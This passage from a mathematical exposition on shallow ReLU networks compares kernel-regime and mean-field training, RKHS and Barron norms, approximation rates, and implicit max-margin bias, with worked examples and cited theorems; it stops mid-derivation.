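The sampling proof drew neurons in proportion to |μ|, which we can only do if we know μ. Suppose we draw them from some other distribution π, relative to which μ has density a(v), and give neuron j the output weight a(vⱼ)/m. The network is still correct on average, and its expected squared error is exactly

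(1/m) · ( ∫ a(v)² s(v)² dπ(v) − ‖f‖² ),

where s(v) is the root-mean-square output of the neuron over the inputs, and ‖f‖ is the same quantity for f.

Only the integral depends on π. The average of |a(v)|s(v) under π is always ∫ s d|μ|, so its mean square is smallest when |a(v)|s(v) is the same for every neuron. Under the best π, every sampled neuron therefore contributes an equal share to the network, a condition Welper calls equidistribution. This refines the scheme we started with, which gave all neurons equal output weights, even those that barely respond to the data. Welper also proves that the expected error is a convex function of π, so any local minimum is global.

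A poor choice of π can make the integral much larger. For the network 10σ(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) − 5σ(−x₂), the best probabilities were 2/3 and 1/3. If both neurons have root-mean-square output 1, the integral is 225 for those probabilities. For 0.99 and 0.01 it is 100/0.99 + 25/0.01, or about 2,600, because the second neuron appears rarely and needs a very large output weight to compensate.

With infinitely many neurons the integral can be infinite, as we saw in Welper's example of |x − 1/2|^α with α between 1 and 1.5 and uniform kinks. The problem is the output weights a(vⱼ)/m, and the neurons may still be adequate. In one dimension, uniformly drawn kinks soon cover the interval, so the network approximates these functions well if we refit the output weights.

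Drawing the directions from the uniform distribution τ gives the random features model, in which the directions don't depend on the target f. If f has RKHS norm ‖f‖_H, the same proof gives a squared error of at most ‖f‖_H²‖z‖²/m. Functions in the RKHS therefore also have a dimension-free rate with these features.

In the earlier example with d = 20, the neuron spread over a cap of 30 degrees has Barron norm at most 1 but RKHS norm about 2,290. Because of this difference in norm, the bound for uniform draws requires about 5.2 million times as many neurons as the bound for draws from the cap. A uniform draw lands in the cap or the opposite one only about once in 5.2 million tries, so the gap is not just an artifact of the proof.

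### Neurons fixed in advance

Refitting the output weights can make up for keeping the neurons fixed in one dimension, but not in high dimension for the Barron ball. The Kolmogorov width of a class of targets is the smallest worst-case error achievable by choosing m functions, which need not be neurons, and approximating every target in the class by a linear combination of them.

Barron's lower bound from the first section, of order m^(−1/d) before squaring, is for functions with a bounded first-order Fourier integral. E and Wojtowytsch also apply it to the Barron space for the ReLU, but the exponent is not quite right there. When d = 1, joining m evenly spaced points on the graph of a function with a kink gives an error of order m^(−3/2), which is smaller than m^(−1). Siegel and Xu find that the correct order for the ReLU is m^(−3/(2d)). The upper bound follows from their three steps above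 if we stop before sampling the remainder, because we then have a combination of fixed neurons with error h^(3/2) = m^(−3/(2d)).

Choosing the neurons to suit the target therefore gains a factor of √m. In high dimension nearly all of the convergence comes from that factor:

| d | Error with chosen neurons | Factor in m to halve it | Error with fixed functions | Factor in m to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
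| 1 | m^(−2) | 1.4 | m^(−1.5) | 1.6 |
| 3 | m^(−1) | 2 | m^(−0.5) | 4 |
| 20 | m^(−0.575) | 3.3 | m^(−0.075) | 10,300 |
| 100 | m^(−0.515) | 3.8 | m^(−0.015) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

For the RKHS, fixed neurons are enough. *Geometry-Dependent Approximation and Stability Properties of Shallow ReLU^k Networks* (Liu, Mao and Xu, 2026) studies networks with fixed directions and free output weights. Let h now be the largest distance from any direction on the sphere to the nearest neuron. If the target has r square-integrable derivatives, with r at most (d + 3)/2, the error away from the boundary is of order h^r. For evenly spread neurons, h is of order m^(−1/d). Functions in the RKHS have (d + 3)/2 such derivatives, so their error is of order m^(−(d+3)/(2d)), which is m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) again.

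So evenly spread neurons approximate the RKHS ball at the same rate at which chosen neurons approximate the much larger Barron ball. Choosing neurons hardly helps within the RKHS, because Siegel's lower bound holds even for functions with this many derivatives. Liu and colleagues prove that extra smoothness doesn't improve the rate for evenly spread neurons either. The error for any given nonzero target smoother than this falls no faster than m^(−(d+3)/(2d)), or 1/m in three dimensions, even if the target has derivatives of all orders.

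E and Wojtowytsch show that approximating Barron functions with a kernel still suffers from the curse of dimensionality when we use infinitely many random features and let the RKHS norm grow. We can work out the rate from the two widths. For any m fixed functions, some function of Barron norm 1 is at least order m^(−3/(2d)) away from all their combinations. If we choose the m functions well, every function of RKHS norm t is within order t · m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) of some combination. Taking m to be a large enough multiple of t² makes the second distance at most half of the first. That Barron function is then at least order t^(−3/d) away from every function of RKHS norm t.

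Averaging a single neuron over a small cap attains this rate. For a cap of angle θ, the RKHS norm is of order θ^(−d/2). The averaged neuron differs from the original by about θ, mainly in a strip of width θ around the kink, so the error is of order θ^(3/2). For d = 20, halving the error in approximating one neuron multiplies the RKHS norm by about 100.

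## Why does kernel-regime training lead to an RKHS norm?

A wide network can usually fit its training data exactly in infinitely many ways. Which fit we get depends on where the weights start and how they move during training. In the kernel regime, with squared loss, training converges to the fit with the smallest RKHS norm. This is easiest to prove when we train only the output weights.

### Training only the output weights

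Draw m directions v₁, …, vₘ from τ, freeze them, and train the output weights in

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼσ(vⱼ·z).

Start every aⱼ at zero and minimize the squared loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is the current error on example i, then in suitable units of time

daⱼ/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢσ(vⱼ·zᵢ).

Let φᵢ be the vector of all m neuron outputs on example i. The equation shows that the weight vector a moves only along linear combinations of φ₁, …, φₙ. Since a starts at zero, it stays in their span.

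Suppose a ends at an exact fit, and let a′ be any other exact fit. Both have the same inner product with every φᵢ, so a′ − a is perpendicular to every φᵢ and therefore to a. By Pythagoras, ‖a′‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖a′ − a‖², so gradient flow has reached the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared output weights.

The quantity (1/m) Σ aⱼ² is also the mean-square density relative to the distribution that puts probability 1/m on each drawn direction. The fit therefore has the smallest norm in the RKHS of the kernel

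kₘ(x, x′) = (1/m) Σⱼ σ(vⱼ·z)σ(vⱼ·z′).

Let Kₘ be the n × n matrix of values kₘ(xᵢ, xⱼ), and kₘ(x, X) the row of values kₘ(x, xᵢ). The trained network is f(x) = kₘ(x, X)Kₘ⁻¹y, and its squared norm is yᵀKₘ⁻¹y. As m grows, kₘ converges to the kernel k of the uniform distribution, and the network converges to

f(x) = k(x, X)K⁻¹y,

the interpolant with the smallest ‖f‖_H.

This training can't reach the Barron solution of the earlier one-example problem, because it can't turn a neuron towards the example.

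*The Generalization Error of the Minimum-norm Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (E, Ma and Wu, 2021) gives a width that guarantees a good approximation. If neuron outputs are at most 1 and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, then 2n² ln(2n²/δ)/λ² neurons keep the smallest eigenvalue of Kₘ above λ/2 with probability 1 − δ. For n = 100 examples, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 26 million neurons. This width is sufficient, but far fewer neurons may be enough.

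At any finite width, the trained function f still has kinks, so ‖f‖_H is infinite. Its norm in the RKHS of kₘ is finite, and this norm converges to the ‖·‖_H norm of the limiting function.

### The norm and the speed of training

The errors on the training set obey dr/dt = −(1/n)Kₘr. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the eigenvectors of Kₘ, scaled to length one, with eigenvalues κ₁, …, κₙ. The error along uᵢ shrinks like e^(−κᵢt/n), while the squared norm of the final fit is

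yᵀKₘ⁻¹y = Σᵢ (uᵢ·y)²/κᵢ.

The same eigenvalue determines how fast gradient flow fits a component of the data and how much that component adds to the squared RKHS norm. If two components have the same size but one has an eigenvalue 100 times smaller, that one takes 100 times as long to fit and adds 100 times as much to the squared norm. Gradient flow therefore first fits the components that add the least to the norm for their size.

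Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, see this as a theoretical reason for stopping early. E and colleagues illustrate it with random-feature models trained on 500 images of handwritten digits. The test error of the least-norm fit peaked at m = n, where the smallest eigenvalue is nearly zero. When they stopped training after a moderate number of steps, the peak mostly disappeared, because the components with tiny eigenvalues had not yet entered the fit.

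### Classification

With labels yᵢ = ±1 and the logistic loss, once every example is classified correctly, scaling up the output weights always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without bound during training, and only their proportions can converge. The examples with the smallest yᵢf(xᵢ) come to dominate the loss, and training keeps increasing yᵢf(xᵢ) for them.

The margin of f is the smallest value of yᵢf(xᵢ) over the training set. With frozen directions, the rescaled network converges to the function with the largest margin among those with norm at most 1 in the RKHS of kₘ. As m grows, this function approaches the kernel max-margin classifier for ‖·‖_H, also known as a support vector machine.

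Chizat and Bach prove a rate for the exponential loss, which has the same tail as the logistic loss. If γ is the largest possible margin and no neuron output exceeds 1 on the data, the best margin found in t steps falls short of γ by at most

(2√2 + √3 ln(n)/γ)/√t.

Their step sizes grow with the output weights. Soudry and colleagues had earlier obtained nearly the same rate, log(t)/√t, with steps that shrink like 1/√t. The bound is weak when the margin is small. For n = 256 and γ = 0.1, it guarantees half the best margin only after about 4 million steps.

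### Training every weight

If we also train the input weights, the features can change and the argument above no longer applies directly. It still applies approximately if they change very little. Take

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·z),

where all weights start at random values of order one. If every neuron's weights move by an amount s in a helpful direction, the output changes by about m · (1/√m) · s = s√m. A change of order one therefore needs only s = 1/√m, or about 1% for a network with 10,000 neurons. For a smooth activation, the error from treating each neuron as linear in its weights is about m · (1/√m) · s² = 1/√m, so it also vanishes as the network widens.

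With the factor 1/m instead of 1/√m, the output changes only by about s. Each neuron then has to move by an amount that does not shrink with width, which is the mean-field regime.

Chizat and colleagues turn this into a general criterion. A model trains lazily if

(distance to the target) × (second derivative of the model) / (first derivative)²

is small at the start, where the derivatives are with respect to the weights. For two-layer networks with a smooth activation and a factor α(m) in front, they bound its average by a constant times 1/√m + 1/(mα(m)). This vanishes for α(m) = 1/√m but not for 1/m.

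If a model's output starts at zero, multiplying it by a large constant α also makes the model lazy, even without great width. Over a fixed training time, the weights move by order 1/α and the output stays within order 1/α of the linearized model's. For a ReLU network, scaling all initial weights up by 10 multiplies the output by 100, so a large random initialization has the same effect if the initial output is kept near zero. Chizat and colleagues did this by pairing each neuron with a copy whose output weight has the opposite sign. They trained a network of 50 neurons on 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, with a three-neuron network as the target. The test error rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the linearized model's test error.

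Jacot and colleagues had already proved that networks of any depth become linear in this sense as their layers widen, if the activations are smooth and every layer has a 1/√width factor. As the width grows, the change in each hidden neuron's output tends to zero, but the neurons' combined change remains significant. St-Arnaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, disputes the usual conclusion that hidden activations stay fixed in infinitely wide lazy networks.

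A linearized network is linear in the changes to its weights, so the Pythagoras argument works again. The features are now the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, and their inner product is the tangent kernel K_T. If f₀ is the network's function at initialization, training with squared loss ends at

f₀(x) + K_T(x, X)K_T(X, X)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).

Training therefore converges to the interpolant whose difference from f₀ has the smallest RKHS norm for K_T. This is the least-norm interpolant only if f₀ is zero, as when neurons are paired so that their initial outputs cancel.

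### The tangent kernel of a ReLU network

For the network with the factor 1/√m, the derivative with respect to aⱼ is σ(wⱼ·z)/√m. The derivative with respect to wⱼ is aⱼz/√m if wⱼ·z > 0, and zero otherwise. Multiplying the derivatives at two inputs and adding up over the neurons gives

(1/m) Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·z)σ(wⱼ·z′) + (z·z′) · (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ² · [1 if neuron j is active at both inputs, otherwise 0].

Suppose all weights start as independent Gaussians with variance 1, and let φ be the angle between z and z′. A random neuron is active at both inputs with probability (π − φ)/(2π). In the limit of infinite width,

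K_T(x, x′) = ‖z‖‖z′‖ ((π − φ) cos φ + sin φ)/(2π) + (z·z′)(π − φ)/(2π).

The part before the plus sign comes from the output weights. It equals (d + 1)k, where k is the frozen-feature kernel and d + 1 is the average squared length of the Gaussian input weights. The part after it comes from moving the input weights. The two parts are equal at φ = 0.

The balance between them depends on the initialization. If the output weights start at zero, changing an input weight has no effect on the output at first, and the tangent kernel reduces to the frozen-feature kernel. This explains a theorem that E and colleagues present for such networks. If the network is wide enough, its output stays within order 1/(λ√m) of the frozen-feature model's throughout training, so training the input weights gains nothing. Here λ is now the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix divided by n.

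### A larger space than frozen features give

The norm in the RKHS of K_T has a description like that of ‖f‖_H. We represent f as an average over random w,

f(x) = E[p(w)σ(w·z)] + E[q(w)·z · 1(w·z > 0)],

and take the smallest value of (E[p² + ‖q‖²])^(1/2). Here p(w) is a number, q(w) is a vector in R^(d+1), and 1(w·z > 0) is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Setting q = 0 recovers the frozen-feature functions, so all of them belong to the new space. The functions multiplied by q jump at the hyperplane where a ReLU only bends, which allows rougher averages.

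To measure how much rougher, *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) expands both kernels in spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sine waves. A harmonic of degree j oscillates about j times around the sphere. Rescaling z = (x, 1) to length one puts our inputs on the unit sphere in R^(d+1), but only on half of it, because the last coordinate of z is positive. Both kernels have zero eigenvalues at odd degrees from 3 upwards. This doesn't matter here, because we can extend any function on our half of the sphere to the other half so that only even degrees appear.

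At large even degrees the eigenvalues fall as follows:

| | Frozen features | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue at degree j | j^(−(d+3)) | j^(−(d+1)) |
| Square-integrable derivatives needed | (d + 3)/2 | (d + 1)/2 |
| Neuron with a kink among the inputs, d = 1 | Outside the space | Inside |
| The same neuron, d ≥ 2 | Outside | Outside |

The squared norm divides each squared coefficient by its eigenvalue. The tangent kernel's eigenvalues decay more slowly than those of the frozen-feature kernel, so its norm requires one fewer derivative. A neuron's Fourier transform falls like 1/ξ² in the direction perpendicular to its kink. With frozen features, the neuron's squared norm therefore contains the integral of ξ^(d+3)/ξ⁴, which diverges for every d. The tangent kernel changes the integrand to ξ^(d+1)/ξ⁴, and the integral then converges only for d = 1.

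One dimension is special because a ReLU on [0, 1] is an evenly weighted integral of steps, σ(x − b) = ∫_b^1 1(x > t) dt, and the tangent kernel's features include steps at every position. In higher dimensions, the same integral needs steps along parallel hyperplanes, which have probability zero when directions are random. This is why the frozen-feature space excludes the neuron.

So the additional functions don't remove the curse of dimensionality. For the wave cos(k w·x) with d = 20, doubling a large k multiplies the tangent-kernel norm by about 1,450. This is half the factor for frozen features, but the Barron norm grows only by a factor of 4.

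However, the tangent-kernel space is not simply intermediate between the RKHS and the Barron space, since in one dimension it contains x² sin(1/x), which lies outside the Barron space. Bietti and Mairal also find a better bound for Lipschitz functions. Approximating one to accuracy ε takes a tangent-kernel norm of order at most ε^(−(d−1)/2), up to logarithms, compared with Bach's bound of ε^(−(d+1)/2) for both the frozen-feature and Barron norms. For ε = 0.1 and d = 20, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are about 3 billion and 30 billion. Bietti and Mairal therefore suggest that lazy training may sometimes be preferable to selecting neurons with a sparsity penalty.

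The tangent kernel's larger space contains less stable functions. Between two inputs z of length one separated by a small angle φ, a function of norm 1 can change by about √(φ/π) under the tangent kernel, but by only φ/√2 under the kernel from the output weights. At φ = 0.0001, the change under the tangent kernel can be about 80 times larger.

Adding layers doesn't enlarge the space further. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (2020) and *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020) show that on the sphere, the tangent kernels of deep ReLU networks have the same RKHS as the Laplace kernel e^(−c‖x−x′‖), a standard kernel that isn't defined by a neural network. For two layers, the match requires biases. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) points out that without them, the missing odd degrees leave some functions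 outside the RKHS.

### Which labels can training fit?

A neuron with a kink has infinite norm in both spaces when d ≥ 2, but kernel-regime training can still fit its outputs on a training set. Chizat and Bach note that ReLU neurons with biases can fit arbitrary labels on any n distinct inputs. The matrix K is then invertible, and so is the tangent-kernel matrix, which is a multiple of K plus a positive semidefinite matrix. With enough width and time, kernel-regime training therefore drives the training error to zero for any labels.

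The RKHS norm determines which of the functions that fit the data training selects. It also measures how hard the target is to learn as data accumulates. The selected function's squared norm, yᵀK⁻¹y, never exceeds the target's squared norm if the target is in the RKHS, but it grows without bound if the target is outside the RKHS and the inputs fill out a region.

"Enough time" can be very long. With abundant data spread evenly over the sphere, the time needed to fit a component of degree j grows like one over its eigenvalue. For d = 20 and large j, doubling j multiplies this time by about 2²¹ (2 million) under the tangent kernel and about 2²³ (8 million) with frozen features.

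Chizat and colleagues saw training stall in much larger networks. They trained a widened VGG-11, a deep image-recognition network, in the lazy regime on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Although the network had far more parameters than training images, it reached only 61.0% accuracy on the training set and 61.7% on the test set, compared with 99.9% and 89.7% under ordinary training. They attribute the low training accuracy to the linearized model's very uneven eigenvalues.

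### Where the kernel description fails

Proofs that a finite network stays close to its linearization often require very large widths. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) examines a theorem for two-layer networks whose required width grows like the inverse fourth power of the smallest kernel eigenvalue. On small test problems with the tanh activation, the theorem requires 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ neurons. The paper tightens one step of the proof by a factor of 36 to 121, but the full theorem still requires impractical widths.

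Kernel-like behaviour can begin at much smaller widths than these proofs require. E and colleagues trained networks on 200 examples of a single-neuron target in 19 dimensions. With 2,000 neurons, the training and test errors closely followed those of the frozen-feature model, but with 30 neurons they did so only at first. The frozen-feature model then stopped improving, while the network's error fell further and its output weights shrank for most neurons and grew for a few.

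Whether a network stays in the kernel regime depends on the loss as well as the width. With squared loss, the outputs only have to change by a finite amount to match the labels. With logistic loss and separable data, they must grow without bound, and the linearization becomes inaccurate once the weights have moved far enough. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) notes that unregularized networks trained with logistic loss leave the kernel regime for this reason. It proves that penalizing the weights' movement keeps a wide network close to its linearization, with an error of order 1/√m up to logarithmic factors, and finds that even a small penalty is enough in experiments. The max-margin result for frozen directions needs no such penalty, because the features stay fixed however large the output weights become.

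E and colleagues also recorded the path norm as they varied the width with 200 examples in 20 dimensions. As the width increased from about 10 neurons, where the network has roughly as many input weights as examples, to 200 neurons, the trained network's path norm rose sharply and its test error rose towards that of the frozen-feature model.

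## When does mean-field training lead to the Barron norm?

Whether mean-field training leads to the Barron norm depends on the loss and on whether training includes a weight penalty. With weight decay, every global minimizer of the training objective also minimizes the loss plus a multiple of the Barron norm, but training may not find one. With the logistic loss and no penalty, training leads to the Barron norm if it converges, by a theorem of Chizat and Bach. With the squared loss and no penalty, no general theorem identifies a norm.

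### The mean-field limit

In the mean-field regime the network is an average over its neurons,

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·z).

The factor 1/m also shrinks every derivative, so we run gradient flow m times faster to compensate. For the squared loss, let rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ be the error on example i, as before, and define

J(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢσ(w·zᵢ).

This is the rate at which the loss changes as we add a little of the neuron σ(w·z) to the network. Where J is negative, adding the neuron helps, and where J is positive, subtracting it helps. Each neuron in the network obeys

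daⱼ/dt = −J(wⱼ) and dwⱼ/dt = −aⱼ∇J(wⱼ).

The width appears in neither equation, so weights of order one move by an amount of order one in a fixed time, however wide the network is. In the kernel regime they move by only about 1/√m.

A network with no factor in front of the sum can also train in either regime. It trains in the mean-field regime if its initial weights have size about m^(−1/2), and in the kernel regime if they have size about m^(−1/4) and the initial output is kept near zero. With m = 10,000 neurons, these sizes are 0.01 and 0.1.

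A neuron's motion depends on the other neurons only through the errors rᵢ, and the errors depend only on how the neurons are distributed. We can therefore follow the distribution ρ of the pairs (a, w) instead of the individual neurons. As m grows, the motion of ρ approaches that of a fluid whose density satisfies ∂ρ/∂t = −div(ρV), where V is the velocity in the two equations above. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen derived this limit in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2018), as did Chizat and Bach in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (2018). Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, reached it independently in the same year.

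The limit is a Wasserstein gradient flow. The Wasserstein distance W₂(ρ, ρ′) measures how far we have to move neurons to turn one distribution into another: its square is the smallest possible average squared distance. Over a short time τ, the flow goes from ρ to the distribution ρ′ that minimizes

loss(ρ′) + W₂(ρ, ρ′)²/(2τ).

Mei and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent stays close to this flow when it uses each example once, the width is much larger than the number of weights per neuron, and the step size is small. They tested the prediction on two Gaussian clouds in 40 dimensions with the same centre and standard deviations of 1.8 and 0.2. With 800 neurons, the histogram of weight lengths closely matched the numerical solution of the limiting equation throughout training. The guarantees are weaker over long times. Bach and Chizat (2021) note in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely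 Wide Neural Networks* that, for the noiseless flow, they can only bound the required width by a quantity that grows exponentially with training time.

The flow may not find a global minimum, even though the loss is a convex function of ρ. Mei and colleagues explain that neurons have to move continuously, so they cannot get from one cluster to another without crossing the gap between them, even if moving them would lower the loss. In the extreme case where all neurons start with identical weights, they stay identical, so the infinitely wide network can only compute a multiple of a single neuron.

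### Growing in proportion to size

For the ReLU we can split a neuron's motion into growing and turning. Because w·∇J(w) = J(w), both a² and ‖w‖² change at the rate −2aJ(w), so their difference stays constant. Suppose that |a| = ‖w‖ at the start, which then remains true. Let q = |a|‖w‖ be the neuron's mass, s the sign of a, and v its direction. Then

dq/dt = −2sJ(v)q and dv/dt = −s∇J(v),

where we keep only the part of the gradient that points along the sphere. The neuron turns at a speed that does not depend on its mass, and its mass grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to the mass it already has.

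Training only the output weights, as in the previous section, does not have this proportionality, because da/dt = −J(v) whatever the size of a. Suppose J stays fixed, and adding one neuron lowers the loss at rate 1 while adding another lowers it at rate 0.9. If we train only the output weights from zero, they stay in the ratio 1 to 0.9. If we train both layers and ignore the turning, the masses grow like e^(2t) and e^(1.8t), so at t = 50 one is about 22,000 times the other. Output-only training spreads weight over every direction that helps, which suits a norm based on the root-mean-square density. Training both layers concentrates the mass on the directions that help most, as a penalty on total variation would.

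### With weight decay

Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/m) Σⱼ ½(aⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖²) to the training loss. By the earlier inequality a² + ‖w‖² ≥ 2|a|‖w‖, rescaling a neuron can lower ½(a² + ‖w‖²) no further than |a|‖w‖, which it reaches when |a| = ‖w‖. Gradient flow with weight decay moves each neuron toward this balance, because a² − ‖w‖² now shrinks like e^(−2λt).

At a global minimum, every neuron is balanced and the penalty equals λ times the network's path norm. Since n neurons are enough for some function that minimizes the loss plus λ‖f‖_B, as Bach showed, a global minimizer of the weight-decay objective at any width of at least n also minimizes

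loss + λ‖f‖_B

over all functions. The objective is not convex in the weights, but Savarese and colleagues point out that the equivalent problem over functions is. They exempt the biases, so in one dimension their version penalizes the total change in slope.

To see what the penalty does, suppose we fit (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) exactly, leaving the biases and the affine part free. Any fit has slope 1 somewhere between the first two points and slope −1 somewhere between the last two, so its slope must change by at least 2. Only the fit that joins the points with straight lines achieves this minimum. The RKHS norm for evenly spread kinks instead penalizes the integral of (f″)², which the natural cubic spline minimizes. On [0, 1] the spline is 1.5x − 0.5x³, and on [1, 2] it is the mirror image.

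| Fit | Total change in slope | Integral of (f″)² | Value at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 2 | infinite | 0.5 |
| Straight lines, corner rounded over a width of 0.1 | 2.05 | 42 | 0.51 |
| Natural cubic spline | 3 | 6 | 0.69 |

The straight-line fit is the network x − 2σ(x − 1), which has a single kink. The spline has kinks at every position between 0 and 2. Rounding the corner slightly raises the total change in slope by only 0.05. It also makes the integral of (f″)² finite, but the integral is still seven times the spline's. With a small weight penalty, the best network is therefore close to the straight lines. If we instead fix the kinks at evenly spread positions and penalize the squares of the output weights, the best fit is close to the spline.

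#### Does training reach the global minimum?

The weight-decay identity applies to global minimizers, so we also need to know whether gradient flow finds one. Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that if the infinitely wide network's distribution of neurons converges, its limit is a global minimizer. The theorem requires the following:

- The loss is convex and smooth.
- Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by c > 0 multiplies both its output and its penalty by c², as happens for a ReLU neuron with weight decay.
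- The neuron's output is a smooth enough function of its weights.
- The initial neurons cover all directions of (a, w).
- A technical regularity condition holds, which excludes certain pathological functions.
- The distribution of neurons converges in the Wasserstein distance.

The growth equation explains why covering all directions matters. With weight decay it becomes

dq/dt = 2(−sJ(v) − λ)q.

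At a global minimum, |J(v)| is at most λ for every direction v and equals λ wherever there is mass. Stationarity is a weaker condition, because it restricts J only at directions that already have neurons. Suppose the flow converged to a stationary distribution with |J(v)| > λ + 0.1 in some region of the sphere. If the initial neurons cover the sphere, a little mass remains in that region. Neurons of the helpful sign turn towards larger |J|, so they stay there, and their mass doubles at least every 3.5 units of time. Even a mass of one millionth would reach 1 within 70 units, which contradicts the assumed convergence.

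The ReLU does not satisfy the smoothness condition, so Chizat and Bach prove a version of their result for a modified ReLU network. Its output weights are fixed at +1 or −1, and each input weight is written as θ|θ|, where θ is the trainable parameter. Weight decay on θ penalizes θ², which is the absolute value of the input weight. The total penalty is then the version of the Barron norm used by E, Ma and Wu, which measures input weights by the sum of their absolute values.

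The theorem applies to infinite width and gives no rate. The same paper includes a small experiment with no penalty and a target made of four ReLU neurons. Training failed with five neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100.

*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) covers more kinds of network, including smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU, which behave like the ReLU only for large inputs, and networks with several outputs and a single attention layer. The paper still assumes that the flow converges, and proves under further conditions on each model that the limit is a global minimizer. It also allows Gaussian initial weights, whereas the 2018 theorem required the initial neurons to lie in a bounded set, and it adds an assumption that corrects the 2018 proof for bounded activations such as the sigmoid. One of its two arguments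 for GELU-like activations requires the inputs to have a density, which excludes a finite training set. The other allows a finite training set but requires a certain function of the neuron's weights to have a non-degenerate maximum.

Petit and colleagues study the loss without a penalty. For the three points, the straight lines and the spline both have zero loss, so both are global minimizers. A guarantee of global convergence therefore does not determine which of the two training converges to.

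### With the logistic loss and no penalty

As in output-only training, the weights grow without bound once the network classifies every example correctly, so the global-convergence theorems, which assume a limit, do not apply. Chizat and Bach instead follow the proportions of the masses. They proved that if these proportions converge, the limiting function has the largest margin among functions of a given Barron norm. In symbols, it solves

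maximize min over i of yᵢf(xᵢ), subject to ‖f‖_B ≤ 1.

For output-only training the corresponding problem has ‖f‖_H in place of ‖f‖_B.

The result comes from two processes that reinforce each other. Let pᵢ be the share of example i in the gradient of the loss. The examples with the smallest yᵢf(xᵢ) again come to dominate. Meanwhile, the mass at direction v grows at a rate proportional to

2s Σᵢ pᵢyᵢσ(v·zᵢ),

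and directions with less than the largest growth rate end up with a negligible share of the total. At the limit, only examples with the smallest margin have weight, and only directions that help those examples most have mass. These are exactly the optimality conditions of the max-margin problem, provided that no better direction was empty from the start.

The assumptions are close to those for weight decay:

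- The initial neurons cover all directions of (a, w).
- The loss falls like an exponential for large margins, as the logistic and exponential losses do. It need not be convex.
- The neurons can fit arbitrary labels on the training inputs.
- The neuron's output has a Lipschitz-continuous gradient in its weights.
- Both the shares pᵢ and the normalized distribution of neurons converge.

The squared ReLU with a fixed output sign satisfies the smoothness condition, but the plain ReLU does not. For the ReLU, Chizat and Bach prove a separate theorem in which they replace the finite training set with a continuous distribution of inputs and assume a strong form of convergence for the gradient. They call that assumption "arguably too strong" and present the theorem as a first step. Whether training converges, and how fast, was open in both cases, even for infinite width.

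More is known about convergence at finite width, but less about optimality. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky, which cover finite ReLU networks with biases in the first layer. Once the loss is small enough, the direction of the whole weight vector converges. Its limit satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the sum of squared weights subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example. If the network is wide enough, the weight-decay identity implies that a global solution of this problem gives the Barron max-margin classifier. But a point that satisfies the first-order conditions may not even be a local minimum, much as a point with zero gradient may be a saddle.

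#### Is it enough for neurons to grow?

Chizat and Bach also analyse a simpler kind of training, in which each neuron keeps its initial direction and only the length of its weight vector (a, w) changes. A neuron's contribution is proportional to the square of that length, so it still grows at a rate proportional to its current size. For the exponential loss, they prove that the classifier approaches the largest possible margin for a given total mass on those fixed directions. After t steps, the best margin so far falls short of this maximum by an amount of order (log m + log t)/√t, with constants that depend on the data. If the directions fill the sphere, the maximiser is again the Barron max-margin classifier.

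So proportional growth is enough to produce the Barron norm, even if no neuron turns. However, filling a high-dimensional sphere takes exponentially many neurons. The network may need far fewer if neurons can turn, but there is no rate for this case.

#### One run through both regimes

How long we train can determine which norm we observe. Chizat and Bach show this in a single run of a ReLU network on two-dimensional data. They drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of 40 and started with a small step size. The classifier first approached the max-margin classifier for the tangent kernel, and eventually approached the one for the Barron norm.

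The large initial weights put the network in the kernel regime at first, and training with the logistic loss eventually takes it out, for the reasons given in the previous section. The kernel stage is visible only if the initial step size is inversely proportional to the scale of the weights.

Vardi describes a related theorem for certain deep linear networks with diagonal weight matrices. If training stops at a fixed loss, such as 10⁻¹⁰, and the initial weights are large relative to that accuracy, the result is the max-margin classifier for the ordinary Euclidean norm. A norm that favours sparse solutions replaces the Euclidean norm only after much longer training.

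The last stage can also be very slow. For a linear classifier trained by gradient descent with small steps, the distance to the max-margin direction after T steps is generally of order 1/log T. Ignoring constants, reaching a distance of 0.1 takes about 22,000 steps, and reaching 0.05 takes about 500 million. As Vardi notes, Shamir proved that a linear classifier can generalize well long before it gets close to the max-margin direction, because it soon has a large margin on most examples.

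### With the squared loss and no penalty

With squared loss, the errors go to zero and training stops after a finite amount of growth. Differences in growth rate have limited time to build up, so the result depends on the initial masses.

We can work out this dependence if we again fix the directions and let neurons only grow or shrink. Put neurons of both signs at every direction, all with starting mass ε, so that the initial output is zero. Integrating the growth equation gives final masses of εe^(2u(v)) for the positive neurons and εe^(−2u(v)) for the negative ones, where

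u(v) = c₁σ(v·z₁) + … + cₙσ(v·zₙ)

and cᵢ is −1/n times the error on example i accumulated over training. The density that remains after cancellation is

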